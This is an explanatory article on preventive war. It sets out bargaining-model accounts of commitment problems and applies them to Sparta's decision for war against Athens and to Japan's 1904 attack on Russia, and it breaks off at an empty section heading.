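# Historical preventive wars and strikes against rising rivals

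## What is a preventive war, and why would a state choose one?

A preventive war is one that a state starts mainly to stop a rival from growing stronger relative to it. The attacker need not believe that the rival is about to strike, or ever will. It believes that time favors the rival, so it prefers war now, despite the losses, to the position it expects to be in years later. Historians have found this reasoning in decisions to go to war across nearly three millennia. A. J. P. Taylor, a historian of European diplomacy, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Other scholars think the motive mattered less, and some very large shifts of power have happened without war.

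In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy (2011) describes such a war as a strategy of using military force to forestall a shift in power toward an adversary. Leaders fear that decline would weaken their bargaining leverage, invite growing demands from the other side and perhaps lead to a war on worse terms. The particular quarrel, such as one over a border or a colony, is secondary to the issue of power. Levy limits the definition to military responses to shifts in military power. Some writers also include wars fought to protect a state's prestige or to rescue a collapsing international order, but Levy objects that this broader definition makes it harder to tell one cause from another. Arms buildups, alliances and covert action can serve the same purpose but fall outside the definition because they stop short of open force.

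One reason to treat prevention as a strategy rather than a type of war is that calling a war "preventive" attributes it to one cause, and most wars have several. Levy knows of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to produce a war. The label is misleading when the motive was necessary but other conditions were too. Levy still uses it as shorthand for a war whose primary cause was the preventive motive, which is harmless as long as one also asks how much of the decision the motive explains and what else was necessary.

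Decline here means relative decline. Levy points out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that a state whose army and economy are growing can still have a reason to attack if its adversary is growing faster, and that this motive depends on how its leaders perceive the trend. Even a gain that leaves the rival weaker than the attacker can be enough if it carries the rival across a military threshold. The clearest example is acquiring a first nuclear weapon. The attacker may then launch a preventive strike on a single facility, though the target can always turn a strike into a war by hitting back.

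Preemption differs from preventive war. A state preempts when it believes an enemy attack is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first, though it would usually prefer no war at all. Levy's example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967. A state that acts preventively wants a war soon because it fears a worse war, or a worse peace, years later. Which side fires first does not reliably distinguish the two, since a state with a preventive motive may try to provoke its rival into starting the war and taking the blame.

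### Why the two sides do not simply make a deal

This explains why a declining state might want to fight, but not why the two states fail to reach a settlement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that most accounts of war do not address that question. War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever division of territory or influence it would produce, both sides would be better off if they could agree to that division without fighting.

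In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In whole dollars, that means any division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The costs of war similarly create a range of settlements that both states prefer to fighting. If one state would win with probability p, and the costs of war to it and its opponent are a and b, the range includes any settlement that gives the first state a share between p − a and p + b.

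Fearon doubts that many wars happen because the thing in dispute, such as a throne or a holy city, cannot be divided. States can pay each other in money or link one dispute to another. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Even if a territory must go entirely to one state or the other, both states would do better to hold a lottery for it than to fight a war with the same odds, because war destroys lives and resources. But the loser of the lottery would have no reason to accept the result.

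That leaves two main obstacles to a deal between rational states. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it, so neither knows which offers the other would accept. Or they may have all the information they need but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon classifies preventive war under this second obstacle, known as the commitment problem.

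### The commitment problem, step by step

In Fearon's model, two states divide a benefit, such as the territory between them, in each of infinitely many periods. The whole benefit is worth 1 per period. Each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the entire benefit forever.

The declining state's choice depends on four numbers:

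- q1, its chance of winning if it fights now
- q2, its lower chance of winning if it fights in the next period or later
- c, the cost that it bears in every period once it has fought
- d, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values the next period compared with this one.

If the discount factor d is 0.9, a benefit one period away is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit today, and an endless stream of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10.

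A declining state that fights now expects q1 − c in every period, which is worth

(q1 − c)/(1 − d).

Now suppose that it waits. From the next period on, the rising state is stronger, and it needs to offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is q2 − c per period. It may have promised more. But no court or government stands above the two states to enforce the promise, and once the rising state has its new strength it has every incentive to break it. What it can do is be generous today, while it is still weak. The most it can give today is everything, a benefit of 1. So waiting is worth at most

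1 + d(q2 − c)/(1 − d).

The declining state fights if the value of war is higher than this upper limit. Rearranged, the condition is

q1 − d·q2 > (1 − d)(1 + c).

Fearon writes it in terms of the rising state's chances and a single one-off cost, but it is the same inequality.

If d = 0.9, c = 0.2 and q1 = 0.7, fighting now is worth (0.7 − 0.2)/0.1 = 5.0 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will drop to 0.3, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.2)/0.1 = 1.9. No offer the rising state can make today will make up the difference, so war follows, although both sides know that it will waste resources. If the chance will drop only to 0.66, waiting is worth up to 5.14 and a deal exists. The break-even point is about 0.64.

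The result depends heavily on how patient the declining state is. If it values the next period half as much as the present one (d = 0.5), with the same steep drop to 0.3, fighting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth up to 1.1. A government that cares little about the future therefore takes the concessions, and its successors bear the consequences.

In this account, the two sides agree about who is stronger and by how much, so the war does not come from a miscalculation. They also understand each other's motives, and the rising state need not be aggressive by nature. The declining state fights because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, not because it expects an attack. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained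 great leverage over a country that relied on oil. The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now.

In the example, a fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.7 to just under 0.64 is enough to cause war, because the rising state sets the terms. It knows that the other side wants to avoid the losses of war and lowers its later offers accordingly, so the declining state bears those losses even if it doesn't fight. Powell uses a version in which the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever peace saves. If war destroys a fifth of the benefit, whoever wins, and the other numbers stay the same, the declining state now fights only if its chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to below about 0.39. Powell's general condition,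 which covers a wide range of such models, is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what is left of the total after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. This is why "large, rapid" shifts are commonly said to cause wars, though how large a shift must be to be dangerous depends on how destructive the war would be and who can dictate terms.

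Powell also applies the same condition to preemption. A state that does not strike first gives its enemy the chance to do so, and when striking first is a major advantage, that is a large and very fast shift in power.

Accommodation can run into the same difficulty when the concession is itself a source of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of their main reasons for refusing was that they could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. But in later work Fearon showed that if each small transfer changes the military balance only slightly, the weaker side will keep yielding small slices rather than fight. War requires a jump in that balance, as when a concession hands over a mountain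 pass or a river line. Powell adds that if war destroys a fixed share of what is at stake, the jump has to be fairly large.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested a two-stage version of the game in an experiment. In each stage, the rising player made an offer, which the declining player either accepted or rejected by fighting. Between stages, the odds shifted in the rising player's favor. Smaller shifts produced fewer preventive wars, which gives the logic some support, although the participants knew the exact odds and governments do not.

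### What the model takes for granted

The model treats the coming shift as certain, but real governments have to estimate it from their own and their rival's past and present capabilities. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) adds this uncertainty to a model of war and finds that commitment problems still lead to war, but less often than the standard models predict. States that keep revising their estimates, and allow for being wrong, have more reason to wait. The paper also reports support for this in data on power shifts and wars between states. If this is right, a window of opportunity, a period in which an attack looks likely to work better than it will later, is less dangerous than the standard models suggest.

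Both states in the model also see the shift coming. That assumption is reasonable for population or economic growth, but much less so for weapons. When the shift would come from a state's decision to arm, *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) finds that peace prevails if the adversary can fully observe the investment, so the danger lies in programs a state might hide.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the two sides can bargain over territory but not over the shift in their relative strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) lets them negotiate over military resources too. A rising state can then give up a weapons program or pull its troops back from a border. This reduces what it could demand later and makes its promise of restraint believable, because it no longer has the means to break it. Chadefaux proves that with complete information, war never occurs in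 such a model, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

States sometimes make such bargains. Chadefaux cites the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, and the withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops from their common border in 2002. Fearon interprets the older European practice of "compensation" similarly. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which weakened their reason to attack it. So a shift in power never fully explains a war unless one can also say why the two sides could not trade some of the power away. Chadefaux suggests domestic politics, the difficulty of exchanging one kind of asset for another, and third parties as reasons. For example, a state that disarms to reassure one neighbor may become vulnerable to another.

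The model also simplifies how the war ends. The winner takes everything permanently, and the commitment problem ends because the loser no longer exists. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves this problem when neither side is destroyed. The objection has merit because most defeated states survive, and many rebuild. It applies even more strongly to a single air strike, which leaves the rival's government, and usually most of its scientists, in place.

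### When the motive should be strongest

Levy expects the preventive motive to be stronger when the shift in power is large, fast and permanent, when leaders expect the rival to use its new strength against them, when they have no other way to protect themselves, and when they have a good chance of winning a war now. Support for these hypotheses varies.

Levy expects a complete reversal of positions to be more dangerous than a partial one. The exception is the step-level shift, a sudden jump in power from an event such as the completion of a strategic railway, a big arms delivery or the acquisition of a first nuclear weapon. Statistics on the size of armies, populations and economies mostly don't reflect such jumps, so the hypothesis is hard to test with numbers alone.

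Whether a shift in power is permanent affects the choice between fighting and waiting. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.3. If it recovers after a single period, waiting is worth up to 5.05, against 5.0 for fighting, even if the rival takes everything while it is strong, so a deal becomes possible. Levy explains Britain's appeasement of Germany in the mid-1930s the same way, arguing that the critical factor was British leaders' expectation that the shift in Germany's favor would be temporary.

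On this account, the speed of a rival's rise matters for two reasons. Leaders who cannot know how far a rival will rise take the pace of its growth as a clue, and a fast rise leaves less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. Levy writes only that speed "might" be important. Krainin (2015) shows that a slow shift in power can also cause a preventive war if it lasts long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay. A long peace at the start of a rival's rise therefore does not prove that the rise was harmless.

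Levy and Fearon differ most on the importance of expected hostility. In Fearon's model, the rising state's character doesn't matter, since any state would use better leverage to get better terms. Levy gives more weight to intentions. An old rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute makes leaders expect the worst from a stronger neighbor, and the motive for preventive war grows with that expectation. In his 1987 article, Levy gives the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who started the Seven Years' War believing that war was inevitable. Levy's version seems more useful for explaining actual decisions, because almost every state has a neighbor that is growing faster, but few attack.

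A declining state has less reason to start a preventive war if it can buy or build weapons, find allies or revive its economy, each of which raises q2 in the model. When there are several great powers rather than two, allies are easier to find, and an attacker has more to fear from bystanders, who may profit when it exhausts itself. Levy's working assumption in 1987 was that great powers hesitate to rely on alliances over the long run, because alliances shift and depend on domestic politics and personalities.

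The choice also depends on a state's chances of winning a war now and the losses it would bring. Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death." A state with poor odds today gains little by acting early, which is why weak states seldom attack strong rivals that are pulling further ahead. Levy's earlier article adds that a state with an enormous lead over a small but growing opponent faces no immediate threat and can wait. For a limited strike, the choice also depends on the likelihood of retaliation, how much of the rival's capability the strike would destroy, and how long the rival would need to rebuild. If it could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk.

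Leaders also weigh the political consequences of a preventive war. When Germany sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, Britain and France could have fought a rival that was still weak. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy reports, argues that they declined partly because they feared that even a successful war would lack legitimacy at home and leave Europe unstable. Levy thinks the argument is important but needs more evidence. Democracies are plausibly more reluctant in general, because their leaders face the political consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. Psychology may make leaders of declining states more willing to fight, since people tend to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and these leaders expect losses.

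Levy admits that the literature on preventive war consists more of separate hypotheses like these than of a single developed theory. The hypotheses are not ranked, so they do not show what a state will do when the shift in power is large and lasting but its odds in a war now are bad, or when the odds are good but an ally is available. Answering that requires looking at decisions governments made, beginning with Sparta's in the fifth century BC.

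## Did Sparta fight because it feared the growth of Athens?

In 431 BC Sparta and its allies went to war with Athens. Sparta had the strongest army in Greece and led the Peloponnesian League, an alliance of cities mostly in the south. Athens had the strongest navy and ruled an empire of tribute-paying cities that had begun as an alliance against Persia. Most of what historians know about Sparta's reasons comes from one man, Thucydides, an Athenian who lived through the war.

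In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides distinguishes the complaints each side made from what he considers the real cause of the war, which is Athens' growth and the fear it caused in Sparta. He writes that when the Spartan assembly voted for war, the allies' speeches moved the Spartans less than their fear of Athenian power, since they saw most of Greece already subject to Athens. He says they had done little about Athens for most of the previous fifty years because they were slow to go to war and had wars of their own at home. They acted once they could no longer ignore its growth and Athens had begun to encroach on their alliance.

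The strength of Thucydides' claim depends partly on the Greek verb *anankasai*, which means "to compel." In Richard Crawley's Victorian translation, Athenian growth and Spartan alarm "made war inevitable." In Charles Forster Smith's, they "forced them to war," and Benjamin Jowett chose almost the same words in 1881. The Strategist's *The Thucydides Trap … or a trap for young players* compares these versions and rates Crawley's as readable but inaccurate. The Greek sentence also leaves open who is compelled. Noonan (1992), in *Thucydides 1.23.6*, takes it to mean both sides and their allies, not Sparta alone.

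Thucydides uses the same verb when describing Sparta's long inaction, where he calls the Spartans slow to fight "except under compulsion." He seems to mean that they were under strong pressure but could still choose. He also reports a debate in which one of Sparta's kings argued against going to war at once, which would be odd to dwell on if he thought the outcome was fixed. "Pressed into war" is probably closer to his meaning than "inevitable."

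### From Corcyra to the invasion of Attica

Athens and Sparta had ended an earlier war in 446/445 BC with a peace meant to last thirty years. Each side kept what it held, and both agreed to submit disputes to arbitration.

The trouble started in 435 on the Adriatic coast, far from Athens and Sparta. Corinth, Sparta's most important naval ally, took sides in a quarrel between Corcyra (modern Corfu) and its colony Epidamnus, and was soon at war with Corcyra. Corcyra belonged to neither alliance, and in 433 it asked Athens for help. In Thucydides' account, its envoys argued that Greece had only three major navies, those of Athens, Corcyra and Corinth, and that if Corinth took over Corcyra's, Athens would face two of them combined. They also claimed that Sparta was already eager for war because it feared Athens. Athens agreed to a defensive alliance and sent ships, which helped Corcyra against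 a Corinthian fleet.

The next clash was over Potidaea, a Corinthian colony in the north that paid tribute to Athens. When Athens tried to remove Corinthian influence there, the city revolted, Corinth sent troops to help it, and the Athenians laid siege. Athens also passed what historians call the Megarian Decree, which barred the people of Megara, a neighbor allied with Sparta, from the Athenian market and every harbor in the empire.

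In 432 Corinth called Sparta's allies together at Sparta to demand action. The Corinthian speech in Thucydides is a clear statement of the preventive motive. The Corinthians accused the Spartans of letting an enemy's power double "instead of crushing it in its infancy." They blamed Sparta for having allowed the Athenians to fortify their city after the Persian War, and threatened that its allies might look for another alliance if it did not invade Attica, the territory around Athens. Some Athenian envoys, who were in Sparta on other business, replied by describing their city's strength and the role of chance in long wars. They asked Sparta to keep the treaty and let arbitrators settle the disputes.

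The Spartans then sent the foreigners out and debated among themselves. Thucydides was probably not there, and he says he made his speakers say what he thought each occasion called for, while keeping to the general sense of what they had said. The speeches are therefore better evidence of the arguments available to the Spartans than of what persuaded them.

Most of the speakers wanted war at once. King Archidamus agreed that Athens was dangerous, but he thought Sparta could gain from waiting. Sparta had too few ships to beat Athens at sea and too little money to build more. Its army could lay waste to Attica, but the Athenians had other land and could import their food. As Thucydides gives the speech, Archidamus warned that the Spartans might leave the war to their children. He advised them to protest, accept the offer of arbitration, and spend two or three years raising money and finding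 allies, "Hellenic or barbarian," who could supply ships or funds. Sparta could then attack from a stronger position if it still needed to. Meanwhile, the farmland of Attica would serve as a hostage, since the Athenians had more to lose while it was undamaged.

Sthenelaidas, one of the five magistrates called ephors, gave a short reply. He told the assembly that Athens was wronging Sparta's allies, who needed immediate help and not lawsuits. He urged the Spartans to vote as their honor demanded and not to let Athens grow any greater. He then had them stand in separate groups according to whether they thought Athens had broken the treaty, and a large majority thought it had.

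In terms of the bargaining model, the two men disagreed about whether Sparta's chance of winning would fall if it waited. Archidamus thought it would rise once Sparta had acquired money and ships. If he was right, Sparta had no reason to hurry. Sthenelaidas did not answer this argument. In Thucydides' version of his speech, only one clause concerns Athenian growth, and the rest is about loyalty to allies.

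Sparta's allies then voted for war too, but they were not ready, and Thucydides says they took a little under a year to prepare. During that time Sparta sent a series of embassies to Athens. One demanded that Athens end the siege of Potidaea and respect the independence of Aegina, an island city under its control, but made it plain that Athens could prevent war by repealing the Megarian Decree. A state fighting mainly to halt a rival's growth would gain little from the repeal of a trade ban, so the offer counts against seeing the war as purely preventive. Thucydides, however, dismisses the embassies as a search for a good pretext for war.

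Pericles, the leading politician in Athens, persuaded the Athenians to refuse. He argued that if they gave way over Megara, Sparta would at once demand something bigger, which is the commitment problem from the Athenian side. He offered to open the markets to Megara if Sparta stopped expelling Athenians and their allies from its territory, and he repeated the offer of arbitration. Thebes, an ally of Sparta, then attacked the nearby city of Plataea, an ally of Athens, and Sparta invaded Attica soon afterward.

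### Was Athens still growing?

Kagan (1989) makes the best-known modern challenge to Thucydides in *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War*. He denies that the rise of the Athenian empire made a clash with Sparta inevitable, and concludes that Athenian power "did not grow between 445 and 435" (quoted by Ali Wyne in The Strategy Bridge's *Revisiting Thucydides’ Explanation of the Peloponnesian War*, 2016). If so, Sparta had less to fear when the war came than it had a generation earlier.

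Deborah Boucoyannis sets out much of the evidence in *Thucydides' The Peloponnesian War*. Athens lost a large expedition to Egypt in the 450s. In 447 a defeat at Coronea drove it out of central Greece, and Megara and the island of Euboea then revolted. A Spartan army entered Attica in 446 and turned back only after a last-minute arrangement that may have included a bribe. Under the peace that followed, Athens gave back four places it had taken from the Peloponnesians. Afterward it mostly held on to what it had. Athens did not intervene when Athenian settlers lost a power struggle at Thurii, a mixed Greek colony in southern Italy. It put down a revolt on Samos in 440, but Samos was already its ally. Corinth itself persuaded Sparta's alliance not to help the Samians.

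This is strong evidence against steady growth up to the eve of the war. It is weaker evidence that Sparta had no preventive motive in 432, because Kagan's decade ends just before the Corcyra affair. According to Wyne's article in The Strategy Bridge, Kagan allows that if Athenian power grew at all before the war, it did so in the aftermath of Epidamnus. By allying with Corcyra, Athens gained one of the three main Greek navies and denied it to Corinth. The Corinthians complained at Sparta that Corcyra would have given the Peloponnesians a very large fleet. The alliance caused a sudden shift in naval power, the area where Sparta was already weakest. Corcyra also lay on the coastal route to Italy and Sicily, so Athens could now block reinforcements from either.

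The argument has limits. The alliance was defensive, and Athens made it because Corinth was threatening to take over the same fleet. Sparta did not vote for war until the following year, after Potidaea and the complaints from Megara. But the timing fits fear of Athenian power better than a decade of little Athenian growth would suggest by itself. It also fits Thucydides' summary, since he attributes Sparta's decision to both Athens' size and its encroachment on Sparta's alliance.

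Wyne argues that if Sparta had worried mainly about Athenian power, it would have invaded Attica well before 431. But it did invade in 446, when Athens was busy with revolts. Wyne also cites scholars who find the Spartans calm or even overconfident. One of them, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, thinks they expected to win the war in a single battle. Such confidence doesn't rule out a preventive motive, since a state has more reason to attack a rising rival while it thinks it can win. A Spartan who expected a short war could also dismiss Archidamus' worries about money.

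### Allies, honor and the fear of revolt

Boucoyannis argues instead that Corinth and the smaller allies pushed a reluctant Sparta into war. She notes that Thucydides calls fear of Athenian power the cause people talked about least, yet the speakers he reports constantly bring it up when urging others to fight. On her reading, the Corinthians used this fear to draw in Sparta, but they themselves were motivated by vengeance and honor after Athens stopped them from dominating Corcyra. She finds little evidence in Thucydides that Athens threatened Corinth, and she stresses that even if it did, Corinth would be the frightened state, not Sparta.

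Her account explains why the crisis reached Sparta when it did, but allied pressure and fear of decline are hard to separate. Sparta's power depended on its league. If Corinth had left, Sparta would have lost its main source of ships, and other members might have followed. A Hoover Institution essay on preventive war describes Sparta as fearing a future in which a growing Athens broke up the Spartan alliance system. Corinth's motives do not affect that calculation, provided the Spartans took its threat to leave seriously, but Thucydides does not report how seriously they took it.

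The speakers also appeal to honor. The Corinthians tell the Spartans not to let the Peloponnese lose the standing it had under their ancestors. The Athenian envoys name fear, honor and interest as the reasons they keep their empire. Pericles treats the Spartan demands as orders from an equal and says that obeying them would be slavery. A quarrel over rank would help explain why both cities refused small concessions. It explains the timing less well, since Athens had claimed equal rank with Sparta for decades.

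Wyne himself puts most weight on the helots, the enslaved people who farmed the land for Sparta's citizens and may have outnumbered them ten to one. When the helots rebelled after an earthquake in 464, Sparta asked Athens for troops and then sent them home, apparently afraid that soldiers from a democracy would encourage the rebels. Wyne argues that as Athens spread democracy among its allies, the Spartans came to see its ideas as a mortal danger. The dismissal of the Athenian troops shows that the fear was real, but it happened more than thirty years before the war, and neither Archidamus nor Sthenelaidas mentions helots in the debate. The argument also depends on Athenian power, because democratic ideas worried Sparta most when a strong state could carry them into Spartan territory.

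The preventive motive therefore explains part of Sparta's decision, and probably more of it after 433 than before. It is not enough to explain why Sparta rejected arbitration when its own king recommended accepting it. A frightened state had reason to refuse, because an arbitrator could have ruled on Potidaea or Megara but could hardly have ordered Athens to give up its power. But a state defending its honor or its allies might also have refused.

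### Victory and its price

Sparta won, but only in 404, after 27 years of intermittent war. Its victory at sea depended on a fleet paid for largely with Persian money, much as Archidamus had advised before the fighting began. The war achieved its preventive aim, since Athens lost its empire and never successfully rebuilt its power overseas, although it kept its democracy. But according to the Hoover Institution essay, the victory led to a war between Sparta and Persia, quarrels with the allies Sparta had fought to keep, and finally the collapse of a Spartan regime that had been stable for centuries.

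### Allison's "Thucydides Trap"

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the case famous again in the 2010s as a warning about China and the United States. His "Thucydides Trap" is the tendency toward war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The novelist Herman Wouk had used a similar phrase about the Cold War in 1980. Allison and his colleagues listed 16 such rivalries from the past 500 years and counted 12 that ended in war. The four exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany.

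The idea soon reached governments. *Thucydides in the Age of Extremes* (Iori and Matijasic, 2022) describes Allison briefing the White House on the Peloponnesian War in 2017. *Putting Thucydides Back into the "Thucydides Trap"* (McKinney, 2015) quotes a 2015 speech in which China's leader, Xi Jinping, denied that any such trap existed, though he added that great powers could make one for themselves by miscalculating. In May 2026 Xi asked President Trump whether their countries could avoid the trap.

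Many of Allison's critics start with the Greek text. He relies on the word "inevitable," the weakest part of Crawley's translation. Oxford Analytica's *IR theorists misrepresent Thucydides* objects more broadly that Thucydides wanted to explain particular events and offered no general law. Alan Misenheimer reaches a similar conclusion in *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, a study for the US National Defense University, and finds the trap useless for prediction. Platias and Trigkas object that the trap describes states stumbling into war through escalation, whereas Athens and Sparta chose war after calculating their interests. Allison never called the trap inescapable, however, as History Guild acknowledges.

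The list of 16 also has problems. Joseph Nye, another Harvard political scientist, objects that Allison has no clear rule for what counts as a case. He adds that the First World War also grew out of German fear of Russia, a rivalry Allison leaves out by pairing Britain with Germany. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that several of the wars began when a rising power's growth stalled and it attacked before its position worsened. The cases are not independent either, since Germany is the rising power in four of them.

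The figure of 12 in 16 also cannot measure how often preventive motives lead to war, because Allison counts wars regardless of which side started them. The historian Arthur Waldron gives the example of 1904, when Japan, the rising power on Allison's list, attacked Russia, an established one. Knowing which state is rising is therefore not enough to determine which has the stronger reason to strike.

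## Why did Japan attack Russia in 1904?

By most measures Japan was the rising state in 1904. It had built a modern army and navy within a generation and had beaten China in 1895. But Russia was gaining on Japan in the region Japanese leaders worried about most, Korea and neighboring Manchuria in northeastern China. On February 8, 1904, Japanese warships attacked the Russian squadron at Port Arthur, a naval base at the southern tip of Manchuria.

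The two countries had managed to share the region before. In 1898, Russia leased Port Arthur and the land around it from China. Japan had won the same territory in 1895 but given it up under pressure from Russia, Germany and France, so most observers expected a furious protest. Nish explains in *Korea, Focus of Russo-Japanese Diplomacy* (1966) that Japan accepted the lease because Russia offered a settlement that put the two countries on an equal footing in a nominally independent Korea.

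That balance did not last. In 1900 Russia sent troops into Manchuria during the Boxer rising, a Chinese revolt against foreigners, and kept them there. In April 1902 it promised China that it would withdraw them in six-month stages, and it completed the first on time. Kuropatkin, Russia's war minister and later its commander in Manchuria, describes the second stage in *The Russian Army and the Japanese War* (1909). Russian troops had already left the city of Mukden when Admiral Alexeyev, who commanded the Port Arthur district, stopped the withdrawal and reoccupied it. Alexeyev also sent mounted troops with guns toward the Yalu, the river between Manchuria and Korea, where a retired official named Bezobrazov was running a timber business that he wanted to use as a screen against Japan.

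### The railway and the lake

Levy lists three ways Japan saw Russian power growing: the Trans-Siberian Railway was nearing completion, the Russian fleet in the Far East was expanding, and Russia was fortifying Port Arthur. He takes the list from Ian Nish's diplomatic history, *The Origins of the Russo-Japanese War* (1985).

The clearest sudden shift in the balance of power would come from completing the Trans-Siberian Railway. Russia had about 1.1 million soldiers to Japan's 280,000, but only about 98,000 Russian soldiers were in the Far East when the war began. The finished line would let Russia send more of its existing soldiers to Manchuria, and get them there sooner.

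The railway section across Manchuria opened in 1903, which left a gap at Lake Baikal in Siberia. According to EBSCO, Russia put off building along the lake's cliffs and instead bought a train ferry from Britain, which was shipped to the lake in pieces. According to a description in *Circum-Baikal Railway*, the ferry carried 24 cars and one locomotive and took four hours to cross. Even if it had sailed day and night and needed no time to load, it could have made only three round trips a day, taking 72 cars east. At the usual Russian load of 40 men to a car, that is fewer than 2,900 men a day. Moving 100,000 men would have taken five weeks, even if the ferry had carried no horses, guns or food.

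In midwinter ice stopped the ferry, and the Russians had to lay rails across the frozen lake. The rest of the line also lacked capacity. *Russia and Japan* (Press, 1904) printed a January 31 cable from London reporting that ordinary goods traffic would stop after February 2 to make room for troops and military stores. *The Baikal Railway* (Star, Christchurch, 1904) reported that in April Russia's minister was still disappointed that the track around the lake would not be ready until August.

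February was therefore a good month for Japan to attack. Japan also had limited time to act at sea. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan’s Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, Japan expected Russia's Baltic Fleet to arrive in October 1904 at the earliest. Until then, Japan had to deal only with the Russian ships already in the Pacific.

### What the British alliance changed

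Japan's chances also depended on who else would fight. In November 1901 the elder statesman Ito Hirobumi visited Russia, where, according to Nish's *1900–1905*, the talks covered an earlier Russian proposal to neutralize Korea. Meanwhile Britain was looking for help against Russian expansion in Asia. According to *The Russo-Japanese War*, it had briefly hoped for a pact with Germany, partly because Germany could tie down Russian troops in Europe. In January 1902 it allied with Japan instead.

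Britain and Japan each promised to stay neutral if the other fought one power and to join the war if a second power entered against its partner. France was Russia's ally, but it now risked war with Britain if it helped Russia in the Far East, so Japan could expect to fight only Russia.

But Britain had not promised to defend Japan in a war against Russia alone, and the treaty was to run for only five years. Levy's hypotheses suggest that an ally can give a declining state a reason to wait, but this treaty did more to improve Japan's odds in an early war than to protect it against a stronger Russia later.

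### Six months of offers

Japan opened negotiations in the summer of 1903. The main record is the Japanese Government's *Correspondence Regarding the Negotiations Between Japan and Russia* (1904), a set of telegrams between the foreign minister, Komura Jutaro, and his envoy in St. Petersburg, Kurino. The government gave the collection to parliament a month into the war, so it had a strong motive to choose telegrams that made Japan look patient. But the collection does include the terms each side proposed.

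| Date | From | Korea | Manchuria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 12, 1903 | Japan | Japan alone advises Korea and gives it military help | Russia has special interests in railways; both sides respect China's territory |
| Oct. 3 | Russia | Japan advises on civil government only; no strategic use of Korean territory; neutral zone north of the 39th parallel | Wholly outside Japan's sphere |
| Oct. 30 | Japan | Japan may give military help; neutral zone of 50 km on each side of the border | Outside Japan's sphere of special interest, but Russia respects China's territory and Japan's treaty rights |
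| Dec. 11 | Russia | Much the same as in October | Left out, except for a railway link |
| Dec. 21 | Japan | No neutral zone; no ban on strategic use, except for coastal works that threaten the straits | Japan asks Russia to reconsider |
| Jan. 6, 1904 | Russia | Japan may advise on all administration; neutral zone and strategic ban stay | Outside Japan's sphere, but Russia respects most existing treaty rights |
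| Jan. 13 | Japan | No neutral zone or strategic ban; Korea outside Russia's sphere | Outside Japan's sphere, but Russia respects China's territory |

By January the two sides had moved closer. Russia had accepted Japan's leading role in Korea, and Japan was ready to leave Manchuria to Russia if Russia would put in writing that the region still belonged to China. Russia had already said so publicly several times. Count Lamsdorff, the Russian foreign minister, told Kurino that Russia objected more to the form of this promise than to its substance, because it regarded Manchuria as a matter between Russia and China.

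The neutral zone was a harder problem because the one Russia proposed lay entirely inside Korea. It would have kept Japanese troops out of northern Korea while leaving Russia free to bring an army up to the border by rail. As the railway improved, this restriction would have put Japan at a greater disadvantage, making the coming shift in power worse.

Russia took 52 days to answer Japan's first proposal, 42 to answer the second and 16 to answer the third. The tsar was at army maneuvers, then abroad. Lamsdorff wanted to consult Alexeyev, who was thousands of miles away in Port Arthur, and insisted on moving the talks to Tokyo. In November the tsar did no business while the empress had an ear infection. Komura complained on December 1 that "a quick conclusion was only second in importance to a satisfactory conclusion." His complaint fits a government that thought time was against it, though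 an insulted government might well have written the same thing.

Japan's published telegrams show that it distrusted Russian promises. In his first telegram, Komura cited Russia's unkept promise to leave Manchuria and argued that Russian troops there would be a constant menace to Korea. Japan raised the broken engagements again in its final note, on February 5. None of the published telegrams mentions the Trans-Siberian Railway, but a government would be unlikely to tell its rival that the railway was a reason for haste. The case that the railway influenced Japan's decision therefore depends on histories such as Nish's.

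Komura sent the order to break off relations at 2:15 in the afternoon. Three hours later, a telegram from Kurino arrived, reporting that Russia's answer was on its way to Port Arthur. Lamsdorff had told Kurino that, in his personal view, Russia still wanted a buffer region and a ban on strategic use of Korea. Russian records suggest that the Russian government had by then conceded nearly everything else about Korea, and perhaps more than Lamsdorff told Kurino.

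### Poor information or a commitment problem?

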